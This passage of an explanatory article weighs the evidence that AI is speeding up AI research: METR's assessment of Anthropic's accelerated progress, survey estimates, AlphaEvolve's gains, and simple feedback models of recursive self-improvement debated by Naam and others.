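Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons that METR itself gives for caution about these figures: the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Because of the redactions, outsiders also have to trust METR's judgment on the cause.

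Surveys are even weaker evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size, the question wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

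### Comparing the total with the known discoveries

METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 years, it contributed

0.8 × 0.9 × 365 = 263 days

AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training was worth two or three days of ordinary progress in efficiency, so it would take roughly 90 to 130 gains of that size in a year to add up to 263 days. The real number would be higher, because AECI scores also rise when developers train with more compute.

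Anthropic may have made many such discoveries and kept them private. But its staff told METR that AI contributes to their research mainly as an assistant, not by itself. So most of the acceleration probably comes from people writing code, finding bugs and running experiments faster. Automatic searches like the one that found Lion are probably a small part of it.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours. Meeting OpenAI's definition doesn't show how much faster the company's models improve.

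Google's evidence is thinner. In October, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases, according to a personal newsletter, therandomarchivist's *2027*. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR's access to Anthropic is an improvement, but it was also voluntary.

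### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Google used Gemini to speed up Gemini's training, and a slightly better Gemini might find the next speedup sooner. Some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) examines how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvements. Its model breaks this feedback into separate effects, according to a note by two of the paper's nine authors, published by METR (2026). The most uncertain effect is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Growth could accelerate only temporarily if data, compute or experiments became the bottleneck, or if AI got better at research without improving much at other things. The two authors don't find the evidence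 for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft, and they list data that companies could release to improve them.

A much simpler model shows why strength matters. Suppose that one unit of improvement helps researchers find *k* further units, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

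1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.5, each improvement eventually produces a total gain of twice its original size, but the process still dies out, whereas it sustains itself when *k* is 1 or more.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put *k* between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simple model, so AlphaEvolve's 1% would eventually be worth between 1.1% and 1.25%. He still expects very rapid progress, and he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing so too.

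The noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his four-part case. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Further acceleration will take exponentially more compute and money. There was no sign yet that progress had sped up.

METR's findings have weakened the last of these. Naam wrote in September, before outsiders knew the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which make the acceleration clear. His main conclusion can still hold, because a company can double its pace while *k* stays well below 1, and a pace that doubles once and then stays there isn't an explosion. Further increases in the pace would be much stronger evidence against him. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

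The evidence on diminishing returns is also disputed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years.

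AI-discovered improvements may add up to more in some parts of AI development than in others. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argues that agents will find pretraining relatively hard to improve, because testing whether a change works at scale takes a long and expensive run. Better prompts and better software around a finished model are much cheaper to test. If he is right, agents will make models more useful through prompts and software sooner than through new optimizers like Lion.
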